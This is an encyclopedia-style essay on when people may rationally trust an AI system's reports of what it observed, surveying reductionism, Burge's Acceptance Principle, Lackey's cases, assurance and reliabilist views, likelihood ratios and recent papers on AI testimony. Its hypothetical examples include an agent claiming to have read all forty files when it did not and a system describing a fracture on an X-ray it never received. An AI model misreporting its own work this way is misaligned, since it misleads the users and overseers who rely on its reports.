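# When people are rationally entitled to trust an AI system's reports of what it observed

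## Observation reports and the philosophy of believing what we are told

An observation report is a statement in which an AI system presents something as seen, heard, read, run or checked. A doctor uploads an X-ray and the system answers, "I can see a hairline fracture near the wrist." A programmer asks the system to search a project and it replies, "I read all forty files, and none of them contains a password." A blind pedestrian points a phone at a crossing and hears, "The light is green and no cars are coming." People often act on such reports without checking them, and sometimes they have no way to check. The question of when people are justified in trusting these reports belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about the similar question of when to believe what other people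 tell us.

Every observation report makes a claim about the world and a claim about access. When a system reports that an X-ray shows a wrist fracture, it claims that the wrist is fractured and that it received the X-ray and based its answer on it. In the pedestrian's case the access claim is unstated, but the sentence would be of little use without it. Either claim can be true while the other is false. A system may receive all forty files, overlook the password, and wrongly report that there is none. Or the wrist may be broken although the system never received the X-ray, in which case the report of a fracture is true by luck, and readers cannot tell this from its wording.

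### How images and files reach a model

Most of these systems are language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes how probable each possible next token is, given its context, which is all the text and other input it has to work from. A multimodal model also accepts images or sound. In a common design, software resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares, and a component called an encoder converts the squares into lists of numbers. These go into the context with the lists that represent the user's words, and the model then continues the sequence with text. The model's access to the picture can fail at any of these steps. The upload may break off, or resizing may wipe out a crack a few pixels wide. The request is also in the same context as the picture, so the words "check this wrist X-ray for a fracture" can make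 a sentence about a fracture more probable whatever the picture shows.

An agent is a model that can act through other software. To open a file, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and a surrounding program carries it out and copies the result into the model's context as text. The model has no other contact with the file. The program may return only the first part of a long file, return an error message, or later drop old results to save space. If the model then reports "I read all forty files", its context contains less than the report implies. The model can also write that sentence without first requesting the files.

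### Reductionism

Philosophers use "testimony" for any statement from which a hearer may form a belief, in court or out of it. They developed their accounts of testimony for human speakers, and they disagree about whether those accounts extend to machines. According to *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020), the standard view is that only humans can testify.

Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, imagines asking a stranger where she grew up. She says Spokane, and you have no evidence for or against her trustworthiness. The question is whether you may believe her.

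Reductionists, following David Hume, say you may believe what you are told only if you have independent grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives two conditions. The hearer must have positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater (a defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief). The view is called reductionist because it holds that learning from others reduces to perception, memory and inference. You hear the words, recall how such statements turned out before, and infer that this one is probably true. Hume left no worked-out theory of testimony. Malagutti (2023) points out in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony* that the view comes from a few remarks in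 Hume's discussion of miracles.

The main argument for reductionism is the danger of gullibility. According to Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust*, reductionists reason that human testimony is so often partial, dishonest or incompetent that a credulous hearer makes a mistake even when the belief turns out to be true. Someone who needed no reasons to believe testimony would be entitled to believe an anonymous blogger on a website picked at random.

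Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect that evidence. To check Alice's word I rely on Bill, to check Bill's I rely on Carly, and to check Carly's I must rely on Alice again or on somebody else. Nobody has time to check enough history, medicine and biology first-hand to judge what people say about them, either. Elizabeth Fricker added that "testimony in general" is the wrong thing to measure, because the same friends may be very reliable about what music they like and unreliable about politics.

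Fricker therefore defends local reductionism, in which the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. This avoids the circle because the hearer can check some reports directly. If a friend reports getting a puppy, you can go and look at it, and after a few such checks you have a track record that doesn't depend on anyone's word. Critics answer that local reductionism still leaves too many people without justification. A three-year-old has no track record for her parents, yet she surely learns from them that there is milk in the fridge. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel knows nothing about the passer-by. Fricker replies by exempting children who are still developing. For the traveller, Tim Kenyon replies that context supplies reasons even when the individual is unknown. This is plausible for asking directions, since most adults have done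 it before and know how it tends to turn out, but context would help much less with a source whose habits nobody has observed.

A further objection to reductionism comes from psychology. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber argue from experiments that people are bad at spotting signs of falsehood. If they are right, and if having reasons to believe a report means watching for such signs, then reductionism implies that we have far less justified belief than we thought. Other researchers, including Dan Sperber, interpret the evidence differently.

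### Anti-reductionism and Burge's Acceptance Principle

Anti-reductionists, also called non-reductionists, do not require positive reasons. They hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says so long as the hearer has no undefeated defeater. Some, such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that the hearer must stay alert for defeaters. The view goes back to Thomas Reid, who compared testimony to the senses. We believe what we see without first proving that our eyes are reliable, and whatever excuses us from that proof also excuses us from proving that speakers are reliable. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they are told, and that they have some natural sense of when not to trust a speaker.

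Tyler Burge gave the position its most discussed modern form in 1993. His Acceptance Principle holds that a hearer is entitled to accept what someone presents as true, if the hearer finds it intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons not to. *What Entitlement Is* (Majors 2015) explains that, in Burge's technical sense, a justification consists in having a reason for a belief, while an entitlement gives the believer a right to the belief without one. A detective who believes that Smith is the murderer needs evidence, such as fingerprints and a motive, and must be able to cite it, while a child who believes that there is an apple on the table doesn't need to cite anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares the child's position to the right to vote, which American citizens have from the age of eighteen without earning it or even knowing about it.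 Burge uses "warrant" for the wider category that includes both justification and entitlement. Many other writers call that whole category "justification", which makes entitlement one way for a belief to be justified.

On Burge's account, a hearer is entitled to believe a source only if the source is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired the ability to understand speech. The hearer need not know that the source is reliable. Someone who ends up among habitual liars, and has no sign that they are lying, is still entitled to believe them.

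But why should speakers be reliable at all? Burge's argument has three steps.

1. An intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source. Only a being with beliefs and intentions, which uses reasons in forming them, produces statements with content.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth. Such a being has perception, memory and reasoning that give it mostly true beliefs in normal conditions, and a rational being does not make assertions on matters beyond its competence.
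3. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth, and the hearer may accept it when nothing tells against it.

Each sign can sometimes mislead. Burge still holds that the connections are a priori, meaning that we can know them by thinking about what reason is, without counting how often speakers are right.

Burge recognized that lying is the weak point in his argument. A perfectly rational person may have strong motives to deceive, so a speaker's rationality seems to guarantee at most that their beliefs are true, not that their statements are. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth, whatever the speaker's private interests. Lying may serve the liar's interests, but it sets one function of reason against another. Without special grounds for suspicion, a hearer may presume that the speaker is not divided in this way.

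Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but rejects this foundation for it. Graham argues that something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm response has the function of detecting danger, and it keeps rabbits alive even though most of its alarms may be false. Burge's argument also requires perception to be necessarily reliable, since people learn much of what they tell us by looking, but by 2003 Burge no longer claimed that it was. Finally, even if reason has the function of arriving at truth, it doesn't follow that it has the function of passing truth on to others. The alternative is that speakers are reliable because of contingent facts about human social life. Burge has also moved some way in an empirical direction. According to Majors, Burge now thinks that a hearer's warrant for accepting any particular statement is always partly empirical, but still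 holds that the principle itself is knowable a priori.

Burge's argument, if it works, covers any rational source, whether "a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob", as Graham puts it. An argument based on facts about human social life might not extend to such unfamiliar sources.

### The notebook dropped by an alien

Jennifer Lackey built the best-known objection to anti-reductionism around a source of this kind. Sam is walking in a forest and sees an alien drop a book. Sam knows nothing about this species or its planet. The book seems to be a diary in English. Sam reads on the first page that tigers have eaten some of the aliens who were exploring Earth, and believes it. Lackey stipulates that the book is a diary in English, that its writer is reliable and that tigers did eat the explorers. Sam has no evidence against any of this, so the belief is justified by the anti-reductionist's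 condition.

Lackey finds Sam's belief irrational. For all Sam can tell, these aliens consider it polite to deceive their readers, their language looks identical to English but uses "not" to affirm things, or the apparent diary is science fiction. Sam has no way to choose between these possibilities and an honest diary in ordinary English, and so ought to suspend judgment. The anti-reductionist can hardly reply that having no reasons is itself a defeater, because that would bring back the demand for positive reasons.

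Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, looks elsewhere for a defeater, among the normative defeaters that Lackey herself recognises. These are doubts that a person ought to have, given the evidence, whether or not the person has them. Sam is an adult who knows many ways in which testimony goes wrong, and who also knows that this source is radically new. Perrine argues that these two pieces of knowledge together oblige Sam to doubt, and that neither would do so alone. Sam's belief would be fine if Sam had found the book without seeing who dropped it and had taken it for a human diary. So would the belief of a four-year-old who saw the alien but had never learned how testimony fails.

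Malagutti objects that this reply uses experience selectively. Sam's knowledge of how testimony fails and how it succeeds comes from humans, but Perrine lets the failures count against the alien without letting the successes count in its favour. If human experience bears on aliens, it should do so in both directions, and if it doesn't, the adult is no worse placed than the four-year-old. Malagutti concludes that only Burge's a priori version of anti-reductionism can withstand the case. The objection has some force, but the asymmetry is less arbitrary than Malagutti suggests. A few examples are enough to show that testimony can go wrong, whereas showing that it rarely does takes a long record, and a record for one kind of speaker may be little evidence about another. Martin Kusch worries instead that Sam may not even be in a position to regard the alien as a person capable of testifying, in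 which case the example does not test the view.

The disagreement between Lackey and Perrine makes little practical difference to someone deciding what to believe. Both think that Sam does not know about the tigers and that an adult in Sam's place should hesitate. They disagree about whether the missing element is a reason to believe or something that removes a reason for doubt, but some experience of how these aliens use their notebooks would provide either.

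### The assurance view

Reductionists treat a speaker's words as evidence, much as a doctor treats a rash. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think this misses what is special about being told something. Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that the speaker assures the hearer that something is true and takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) describes telling as an invitation to trust, in which the speaker takes over part of the hearer's responsibility for the belief. On this view, the speaker's assurance must provide at least part of the justification for the hearer's belief. A speaker gives an assurance only if they intend the hearer to gain a reason to believe, and to gain it by recognising that intention.

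The argument that an assurance gives a special kind of reason for belief starts from the speaker's intention. My fingerprint on the counter is evidence that I was in the shop whether or not I meant to leave it, but I can't give an assurance by accident. *The Exchange of Words*, a review of Moran's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives another example. If I walk to the fridge, obviously to get another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it, but I have taken no responsibility for your believing so. If I tell you that there is beer in the fridge, I have taken that responsibility. The reviewer accepts this contrast but doubts what Moran concludes from it, since in a common sense of "evidence" an assurance is simply a distinctive kind of evidence.

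Lackey's eavesdropper case strengthens the doubt. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Evelyn knows the friend as well as you do and judges honesty just as well. Only you received an assurance, yet it is hard to see how your belief is any better supported than Evelyn's. Moran can answer that an assurance gives the hearer a reason and that background conditions settle whether the reason is a good one. But if those conditions include the friend's honesty and knowledge, then the conditions, rather than the assurance, seem to support your belief, and they support Evelyn's too. Only you, however, have standing to complain if the shop is shut. Another objection is that the definition of telling requires a lot of both parties. Most children under five or six cannot recognise someone's intention that they recognise an intention, yet they still learn from their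 parents.

### Reliabilism and the hybrid views

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. Testimony involves two processes: one leads the speaker to make the statement, and the other is how the hearer takes it in and filters it. A case of Goldberg's shows why many reliabilists count both. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and Fred tells her that Barney was at a conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, Fred has made it up, for the first time in his life, and Barney happens to have been there. Wilma takes in and filters the statement in the same way in both versions, but she knows where Barney was only in the first. An AI system that reports a fracture on an X-ray it never received is in the same position as Fred in the second version.

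A speaker's beliefs may matter less than how the statement came about. Lackey describes Stella, a creationist teacher who does not believe in human evolution but teaches it accurately from textbooks she has read. Her pupils seem to learn from her that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. If they do, a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it.

Reliabilists have trouble with hearers who cannot tell good sources from bad. Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that one motorway is jammed. Umar, who is unreliable, tells you that another is clear. You have no reason to prefer either of them. A reliabilist who judges your belief by the speaker's reliability must say that you are justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, which many people find absurd. One response uses a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in connection with deceived perceivers,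 between being blameless in a belief and having the further standing that contributes to knowledge. You are blameless for believing Umar, but your belief lacks that further standing. This seems fair to you, but it doesn't help you choose a road.

Several philosophers combine conditions from the rival camps. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey defends what she calls dualism, in which speaker and hearer must each contribute something. The statement must be reliable, and the hearer must be a properly functioning recipient in a suitable environment, with no undefeated defeaters and some positive reasons. Those reasons can be weaker than a reductionist would require, as long as they keep reliance on the speaker from being irrational, because the speaker's actual reliability supplies the rest of the justification. Sam fails only the positive reasons condition. Critics reply that such mixtures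 tend to inherit the problems of their parts, and the three-year-old is the obvious example. Lackey answers with studies suggesting that even very young children respond to reasons for trusting one speaker over another.

### Defeaters and the likelihood ratio

A rebutting defeater is evidence that the statement is false, as when a radiologist looks at the same X-ray and finds the bone intact. An undercutting defeater weakens the source's support for the statement, as when the upload record shows that the X-ray never arrived. Further information can defeat a defeater. In Malagutti's example, you distrust a speaker because they often lie, then learn that a highly reliable polygraph rated the statement truthful. Similarly, the record of the failed upload is no longer a reason for doubt if it turns out to belong to another patient.

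Positive reasons also come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to several writers, Alvin Goldman among them, who analyse how a hearer can acquire such reasons with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The quantity that matters in it is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a report is if its content is true than if it is false:

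likelihood ratio = P(report, if the content is true) ÷ P(report, if the content is false)

Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the report is no evidence.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 wrist X-rays at a clinic show a fracture. A system reports a fracture for 90 of those 100 and, wrongly, for 90 of the other 900. The probability of a report is 0.9 when there is a fracture and 0.1 when there is not, so the ratio of the two is 9. A report raises the odds of a fracture from 1:9 to 1:1, which matches the count, since 90 of the 180 reports are correct. A second system reports a fracture for 30 percent of X-rays regardless of what they show. Its ratio is 1, so the probability of a fracture is still 10 percent after its report.

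A system can be right most of the time and still have a ratio of 1. A third system reports "no fracture" every time. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 X-rays, the same number as the first system, which correctly identifies 90 fractures and 810 sound wrists. The two are equally reliable if we only count true beliefs, but the third system's reports carry no information about any particular wrist. A reliabilist who doesn't want to call beliefs based on those reports justified has to require that the process respond to the fact, not just agree with it most of the time.

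The same arithmetic covers defeaters. If the X-ray never reached the first system, the ratio for that system's report drops from 9 to just 1 and the probability of a fracture returns to 10 percent, unless the doctor's request happened to describe the injury. The radiologist's contrary finding is separate evidence with its own ratio, which is below 1. In the notebook case, Sam has no obvious figure for either the numerator or the denominator of the ratio.

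The access claim has its own likelihood ratio, which can differ from the ratio for the claim about the world. Suppose an agent reads all forty files in 95 of 100 jobs but ends every job with the sentence "I read all forty files." The sentence is true 95% of the time, but because it appears after every job, it gives a programmer no evidence about whether the agent read all the files in a particular job.

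## Whether an AI's report is testimony or an instrument reading

You can learn the temperature from a thermometer that points to 26°C, and you can learn from a friend that the 39th President of the United States was Jimmy Carter. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) asks whether a chatbot is more like the thermometer or the friend. A chatbot is a machine, like the thermometer, but if you ask ChatGPT who the 39th President was and it answers "It's Jimmy Carter", the exchange looks almost exactly like the one with the friend.

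*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between a mere source of information and an informant to describe how we treat thermometers and friends differently. We check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. We ask whether an informant is sincere and well placed to know, challenge what they say, and take it seriously when they withdraw a statement. People treat AI systems in both ways, since engineers measure a chatbot's error rate while users ask it, "Are you sure?"

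The classification matters because it can change whether a user needs evidence that an AI system is reliable before believing its report. Suppose a system tells a programmer, "I read all forty files." If the system counts as a speaker, and if the anti-reductionists are right about testimony, the programmer may believe the report unless there is some reason for doubt. If the system is an instrument, most philosophers who write about instruments would say that the programmer needs some reason to think it works. Courts face a similar question of classification when someone offers AI output as evidence.

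### Sosa's conditions and the imperfect clock

In 2006, Ernest Sosa set out two conditions for instrument-based belief. The instrument must be reliable in the situation in which you use it, and you must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. With a thermometer, for instance, you may have often seen it give good results, or other people may have told you that it is a good way to find out the temperature. You don't have to know how it works. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, explains that Sosa exempts our senses from the second condition because evolution gave us perception and its reliability together, whereas we need some rational basis for accepting what a device shows.

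Keith Lehrer's earlier account is stricter, requiring users to evaluate the instrument's trustworthiness and be able to answer objections to relying on it. Freiman objects that Lehrer never says how much of the instrument's inner workings a user must understand. This objection is stronger for language models than for thermometers, because even a language model's developers only partly understand how it works.

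Sosa also thinks that testimony is a form of instrumental knowledge, because we can't look into other people's minds and so use language as an instrument for finding out what they think. On this view, the friend and the thermometer are much less different than they seemed, and it matters little which of them a chatbot resembles. Freiman and Miller object that people say so many false things that we could never learn from testimony if doing so required testimony to be generally reliable. This objection is too quick, because Sosa can ask whether a particular speaker is reliable on a particular subject, just as he asks whether a particular thermometer is reliable in a particular room.

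One objection to Sosa's account of instruments is that no instrument is perfectly accurate. The standard second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from caesium atoms under conditions that nobody can produce, such as absolute zero. Every atomic clock ticks at a slightly different pace, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures calculates standard time as a weighted average of several clocks. Similarly, water and mercury thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath, and scientists had to adjust them using background theory about the source of the discrepancy. If an instrument has to be perfectly accurate to be reliable, then nobody has ever had a justified belief about the time from looking at a clock.

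Iizuka replies that people who see a clock showing 1:55:06 usually believe that it is about 1:55, not exactly 1:55:06, and a small error in the clock does no harm to that belief. Iizuka also drops the requirement that the instrument be reliable, because the position of an ordinary clock's hands is not a statement, so it is neither true nor false, and the clock cannot tend to produce truths. The user instead needs the instrument to be stable, meaning that its output varies with the facts in a constant way. Iizuka keeps a clock at home ten minutes fast, and knows when it reads 1:55 that the time is about 1:45. Nobody could learn the time from a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. On the revised account, an instrument-based belief is justified if the instrument is stable, the user properly believes that it is, and the user has a reliable way of turning the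 output into a belief.

Requiring a report to vary with the fact it reports is a better condition than requiring it to be accurate. It also fits the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the report is if the fact holds with how probable it is otherwise. A clock set ten minutes fast is always wrong, but it is far more likely to read 1:55 at 1:45 than at any other time, so that reading is strong evidence that it is 1:45. If an agent says "I read all forty files" whether or not it did, its report is no evidence that it read them, however often the report is true.

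Freiman also worries that accounts of instruments leave out language. When the green light on a phone charger comes on, philosophers can discuss what caused the light and whether your eyes are working, but you supply the sentence "the battery is full" yourself. Because a chatbot supplies the sentence for you, Freiman proposes a new category, "technology-based beliefs", for what we learn from such devices. Iizuka points out that nobody has yet said when a technology-based belief is justified. It is also doubtful that the sentence makes so much difference. If a thermometer announced "twenty-six degrees" aloud instead of showing it on a dial, you would still want to know whether it was calibrated.

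### The case for machine testimony

Airports use automated voices to announce departures. Elizabeth Fricker calls such announcements "fake testimony", but concedes that a passenger who learns that the voice is synthetic still has the same basis for believing the announcement. Freiman and Miller ask why the announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since its function and the passenger's experience are the same. They suggest calling the computer's version "quasi-testimony". One difference they identified in 2020 was that computers could not easily switch contexts or respond sensibly in contexts they had not been programmed for, but language models have since overcome that limitation.

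Fricker's concession covers fewer cases than it seems to. She thinks the passenger may believe the announcement because it relays what is known, and somebody at the airline does know when the plane leaves. When an AI system reports a fracture on an X-ray that no doctor has looked at, nobody already knows about the fracture, so the report is evidence only if it counts as a new observation.

Burge's defence of testimony seems to reach further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later extended it to computer-aided proof. Mathematicians accept some theorems, such as the four-colour theorem, whose proofs include more cases than anyone could check by hand. In a 1998 paper, Burge argued that someone who relies on a computer for such a proof can still know the theorem a priori. His Acceptance Principle presupposes a rational source, but the computer need not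 be that source, since rational people designed the program. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) identifies two default entitlements in Burge's argument: a hearer may rely on her own understanding of the message and on the rationality of its source.

The second entitlement is hard to extend to a language model's observation reports. The model's sentences are intelligible because it learned from text that rational people wrote, but those people never saw the forty files or the X-ray. Their rationality explains why "I read all forty files" is a well-formed sentence, but it gives no reason to think the sentence is true on this occasion. Computer proof is an easier case because a proof does not depend on anyone's observations.

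Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots can testify, and contrasts what we learn from them with what we learn from a calculator or a sundial. Iizuka reports the criterion that a machine can be a testifier if it is able to deceive or withhold information depending on the situation, which a sundial cannot do. People may then form justified beliefs from the machine's testimony if it is reliable. Iizuka doubted that the chatbots of the time had this ability. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also defends AI testimony with an argument from deception, and concludes that an intermediate category of quasi-testimony is unnecessary. Under this criterion, evidence that a system can deceive people would be grounds for classing it as a testifier rather than an instrument, but also a reason for users to trust it less.

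*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) defines AI-testimony as an output that meets three conditions, none of which depends on what goes on inside the machine.

1. It states a proposition, or people can infer one from it, as drivers infer from a siren that there is an emergency.
2. An AI generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no human directly involved. This excludes a defibrillator that plays the recorded words "Attach the sticky pads to the patient's skin", and a phone that reads out a text message from your brother.
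3. The person who receives it experiences it much as they would experience the same statement from a human. This is a matter of degree, and a humanoid robot that talks to you face to face meets the condition more fully than a text chat.

A virtual assistant that looks up the number of COVID-19 vaccine doses given worldwide and tells you the total meets all three conditions. So does a system that describes a fracture on an X-ray it never received. Freiman adds that the hearer can gain knowledge from the statement only if it is true, but does not require the system to be reliable or the hearer to have any justification. Read literally, the definition would allow a patient to know about a fracture from the system's lucky guess. The definition identifies a subject for study but does not settle when anyone should believe such a report.

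Lackey gives a reason to think that a source's words can matter more than its beliefs. In *Learning from Words* she holds that we learn from a speaker's statements themselves, rather than from the beliefs they express. Her example is Bertha, a consistent liar. Because of a brain lesion, Bertha believes that a deer is a horse when she sees one. She also lies about the animals she sees, and another lesion has made her lies so regular that they cancel out her mistakes, so she says she saw a deer when she has seen one. She is neither competent nor sincere, but what she says about wild animals is nearly always true, and it seems that her neighbours can learn from her that there is a deer on the path. Fricker holds that a speaker must know what she tells us, and not just be reliable. Lackey replied to her in *Reliability and knowledge in the epistemology of testimony*.

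If Bertha's neighbours can learn about deer from her, then an AI system's lack of beliefs or sincerity is no objection to learning from it. Lackey does not draw this conclusion, because she thinks we acquire testimonial beliefs only from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. But her example makes it hard to see what a hearer loses when a source without these states produces equally reliable words. Such reliability can be fragile, though. Bertha's reports are true only while her two faults cancel each other out, and if a surgeon repaired one of them, she would start reporting deer as horses. A neighbour who knew her history would want her reports checked regularly.

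### Cooperation, responsibility and trust

One reason for denying that machines testify is that a testifier must intend to tell somebody something. Freiman replies that we learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries although she did not write them for us. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks arguments about intention miss the main issue. Defenders of machine testimony can grant that a language model has no intentions and still say that its sentences pass on information in the same way as ours, because they are reliably caused by a state that carries the information. Almotahari argues that human speech passes on knowledge differently.

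Almotahari's argument starts from Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which speakers cooperate. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly. For example, if you ask me the way to the station, I try to give you correct directions. Almotahari argues that language models are not capable of this respect, so they cannot cooperate. On this view, asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as speakers do in the best cases, which requires the ability to cooperate. Almotahari concludes that present-day language models cannot make assertions.

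Almotahari argues on moral grounds that a model trained to be helpful lacks discursive respect. When two parties work together and one shows the other respect, the other owes respect in return, and would otherwise be mooching. We do not owe language models that kind of respect, so they are not showing it to us. Someone who thinks a helpful model does have discursive respect could agree that we owe it nothing but deny that respect must always be returned. A disposition to take account of someone's goals may be common in things that have no moral standing.

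Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open whether a user should believe what the system reports. Almotahari uses "assertion" for one way of passing on knowledge, and allows that people may learn from a language model as they learn from a reliable clock. In Craig's terms, the model would then be an indicator rather than an informant. But if the conclusion is right, a patient would not be entitled to believe a report of a fracture on the grounds that the system would have mentioned a fracture only if it cared whether there was one.

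Other philosophers emphasise responsibility. Fricker holds that people who tell us something are responsible for its truth, and Sanford Goldberg argues that a testifier must be open to assessment as rational and responsible. If a computer gives us false information, Goldberg writes, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. Annette Baier made a similar point about trust. A person you trust can betray you, whereas a shelf that collapses only disappoints you. These views fit well with the assurance view, and they imply that "I can see a hairline fracture" gives you no reason of that kind when a machine says it, unless somebody else takes responsibility for its truth.

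Freiman suggests looking for responsibility among the people and institutions that produce the technology, but this is often difficult. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result, no single person may meet the usual conditions for blame. If an agent falsely reports that it read a file, the cause may lie with the company that trained the model, the company that wrote the surrounding program, or the customer who set a limit on file size.

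In *Epistemically engineered environments*, Goldberg keeps the distinction between speakers and instruments but holds that we rely on instruments within social practices, which create expectations of other people. A driver who glances at the fuel gauge expects the manufacturer to have tested it and the garage to have dealt with known faults. The driver has probably never checked the gauge against the tank, but this doesn't seem careless, because other people have made the car a place where one can rely on gauges.

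This explains how someone can reasonably rely on a device without a track record of their own with it. If a hospital tests an X-ray system on its own patients and monitors its errors, a doctor there is in a position like the driver's. But a programmer who connects a new model to a folder of files may have nobody to do what the manufacturer and the garage do for the driver. The model's developer may have tested it on other tasks, and nobody may be monitoring how it performs on this one.

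### Taking a report at face value

Iizuka proposes to look at what the hearer does with the machine's output instead of asking what the machine is. If you take a statement at face value, you regard its source as a testifier, and if you use it as a clue to something else, you regard the source as an instrument. In the first case your belief has to meet the conditions for testimony-based belief, and in the second those for instrument-based belief, whether the source is a human or a machine.

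People sometimes regard other people as instruments in this sense. Iizuka imagines a man who looks and talks like everyone else but sees all colours reversed, so he calls a clear sky yellow. A researcher who has observed him for some time can hear "the sky is yellow" and learn that it is blue. In a more familiar example, the investor Joseph Kennedy is said to have sold his shares before the crash of 1929 because a shoeshine boy had advised him to buy. Whether Kennedy was justified in believing that prices would fall depends on whether such tips indicate a coming fall and how good his reasons were for thinking they do.

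Iizuka's main AI example is translation. ChatGPT often rendered the philosophers' term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a fight or a lawsuit. A philosopher who had noticed this could correct the word each time and get a good translation from an unreliable translator. It is easier to learn and correct for a chatbot's errors than a person's. Most of us would find it disrespectful to study a friend's errors by asking the same question in twenty slightly different forms, but nobody minds doing this to a chatbot. A chatbot also has millions of users, who can tell each other about its quirks.

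The proposal describes well what experienced users do, but it depends on the quirks being regular. A correction that works for one version of a model may fail for the next. And some outputs are no help in working out what the agent observed. If an agent writes "I read all forty files" after every job, a programmer who knows this can infer from the sentence that the job has ended, but not which files the agent opened.

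### How much a hearer's own judgment adds

Hearers who take reports at face value need not believe all of them. The philosopher Adam Carter has suggested, drawing on Graham's work, that people can learn from ChatGPT because they filter what it tells them. Iizuka uses a simple model to show how much this could achieve. Let *a* be the probability that a statement from the AI is true. Let *b* be the hearer's skill, the probability that the hearer correctly judges a true statement to be true or a false one to be false. The hearer believes the statements that seem true and ignores the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement is true, given that the hearer believes it, is

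P(true given believed) = ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

The numerator is the probability that a statement is true and the hearer believes it. The denominator adds the probability that it is false and the hearer believes it. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 statements and *a* is 0.6, so 600 are true and 400 are false.

| Hearer's skill *b* | True statements believed | False statements believed | Share of beliefs that are true |
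|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 540 | 40 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 360 | 160 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 0.60 |

According to Iizuka, a hearer with a skill of 0.9 can form beliefs that are true 93 percent of the time from a source that is wrong four times in ten. With a skill of 0.6, the hearer's beliefs are true nine percentage points more often than if the hearer believed everything. A skill of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, so the hearer gains no accuracy and misses half of the true statements.

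The formula is the likelihood-ratio rule in another form. The odds that a statement is true are *a* to 1 − *a*, and the hearer's acceptance multiplies them by *b* ÷ (1 − *b*), which is 9, 1.5 or 1 in the three rows of the table. In the top row, the AI supplies the statements, but nearly all of the reliability comes from the hearer's skill. If the AI were right only half the time, 90 percent of the beliefs formed by a hearer with a skill of 0.9 would still be true.

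Iizuka assumes that hearers are equally good at recognising truths and falsehoods. Hearers may well be worse at recognising falsehoods, because a language model writes both in the same fluent style. If a model makes 600 true statements and 400 false ones, a hearer who accepts 90 percent of the true ones and half of the false ones will believe 540 truths and 200 falsehoods, so only 73 percent of those beliefs will be true.

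We can't assume that *b* is high. Iizuka notes that we don't know whether AI systems give signs of falsehood as people do, or whether we could detect those signs. People also tend to project human characteristics onto programs, which may lead them to apply the wrong filter. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies we use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Observation reports are harder to check than translations. A translator who knows both languages can compare the output with the original, but a blind pedestrian who is told that the light is green has little to check the report against except the sound of the traffic. Without such a clue, *b* is close to 0.5, and the belief is only as reliable as the system.

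### Two proposals from 2026

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that new definitions such as Freiman's do little to answer the questions people have about AI. Bell proposes accepting that AI systems are not testifiers but modeling them as if they were, much as scientists use one system as a model for another. The method relies on the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogy. A conclusion about human testifiers carries over to an AI system if the two share observable properties, if those properties explain the conclusion in the human case, and if no known difference between the two would break that connection.

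Someone choosing between two human experts in an unfamiliar subject can look at their track records, whether other experts agree with them, and their interests and biases. Bell argues that the same things help in choosing between two AI systems, because they bear on which source is more likely to be right. On Bell's view, it doesn't matter for this choice that AI systems lack beliefs and sincerity.

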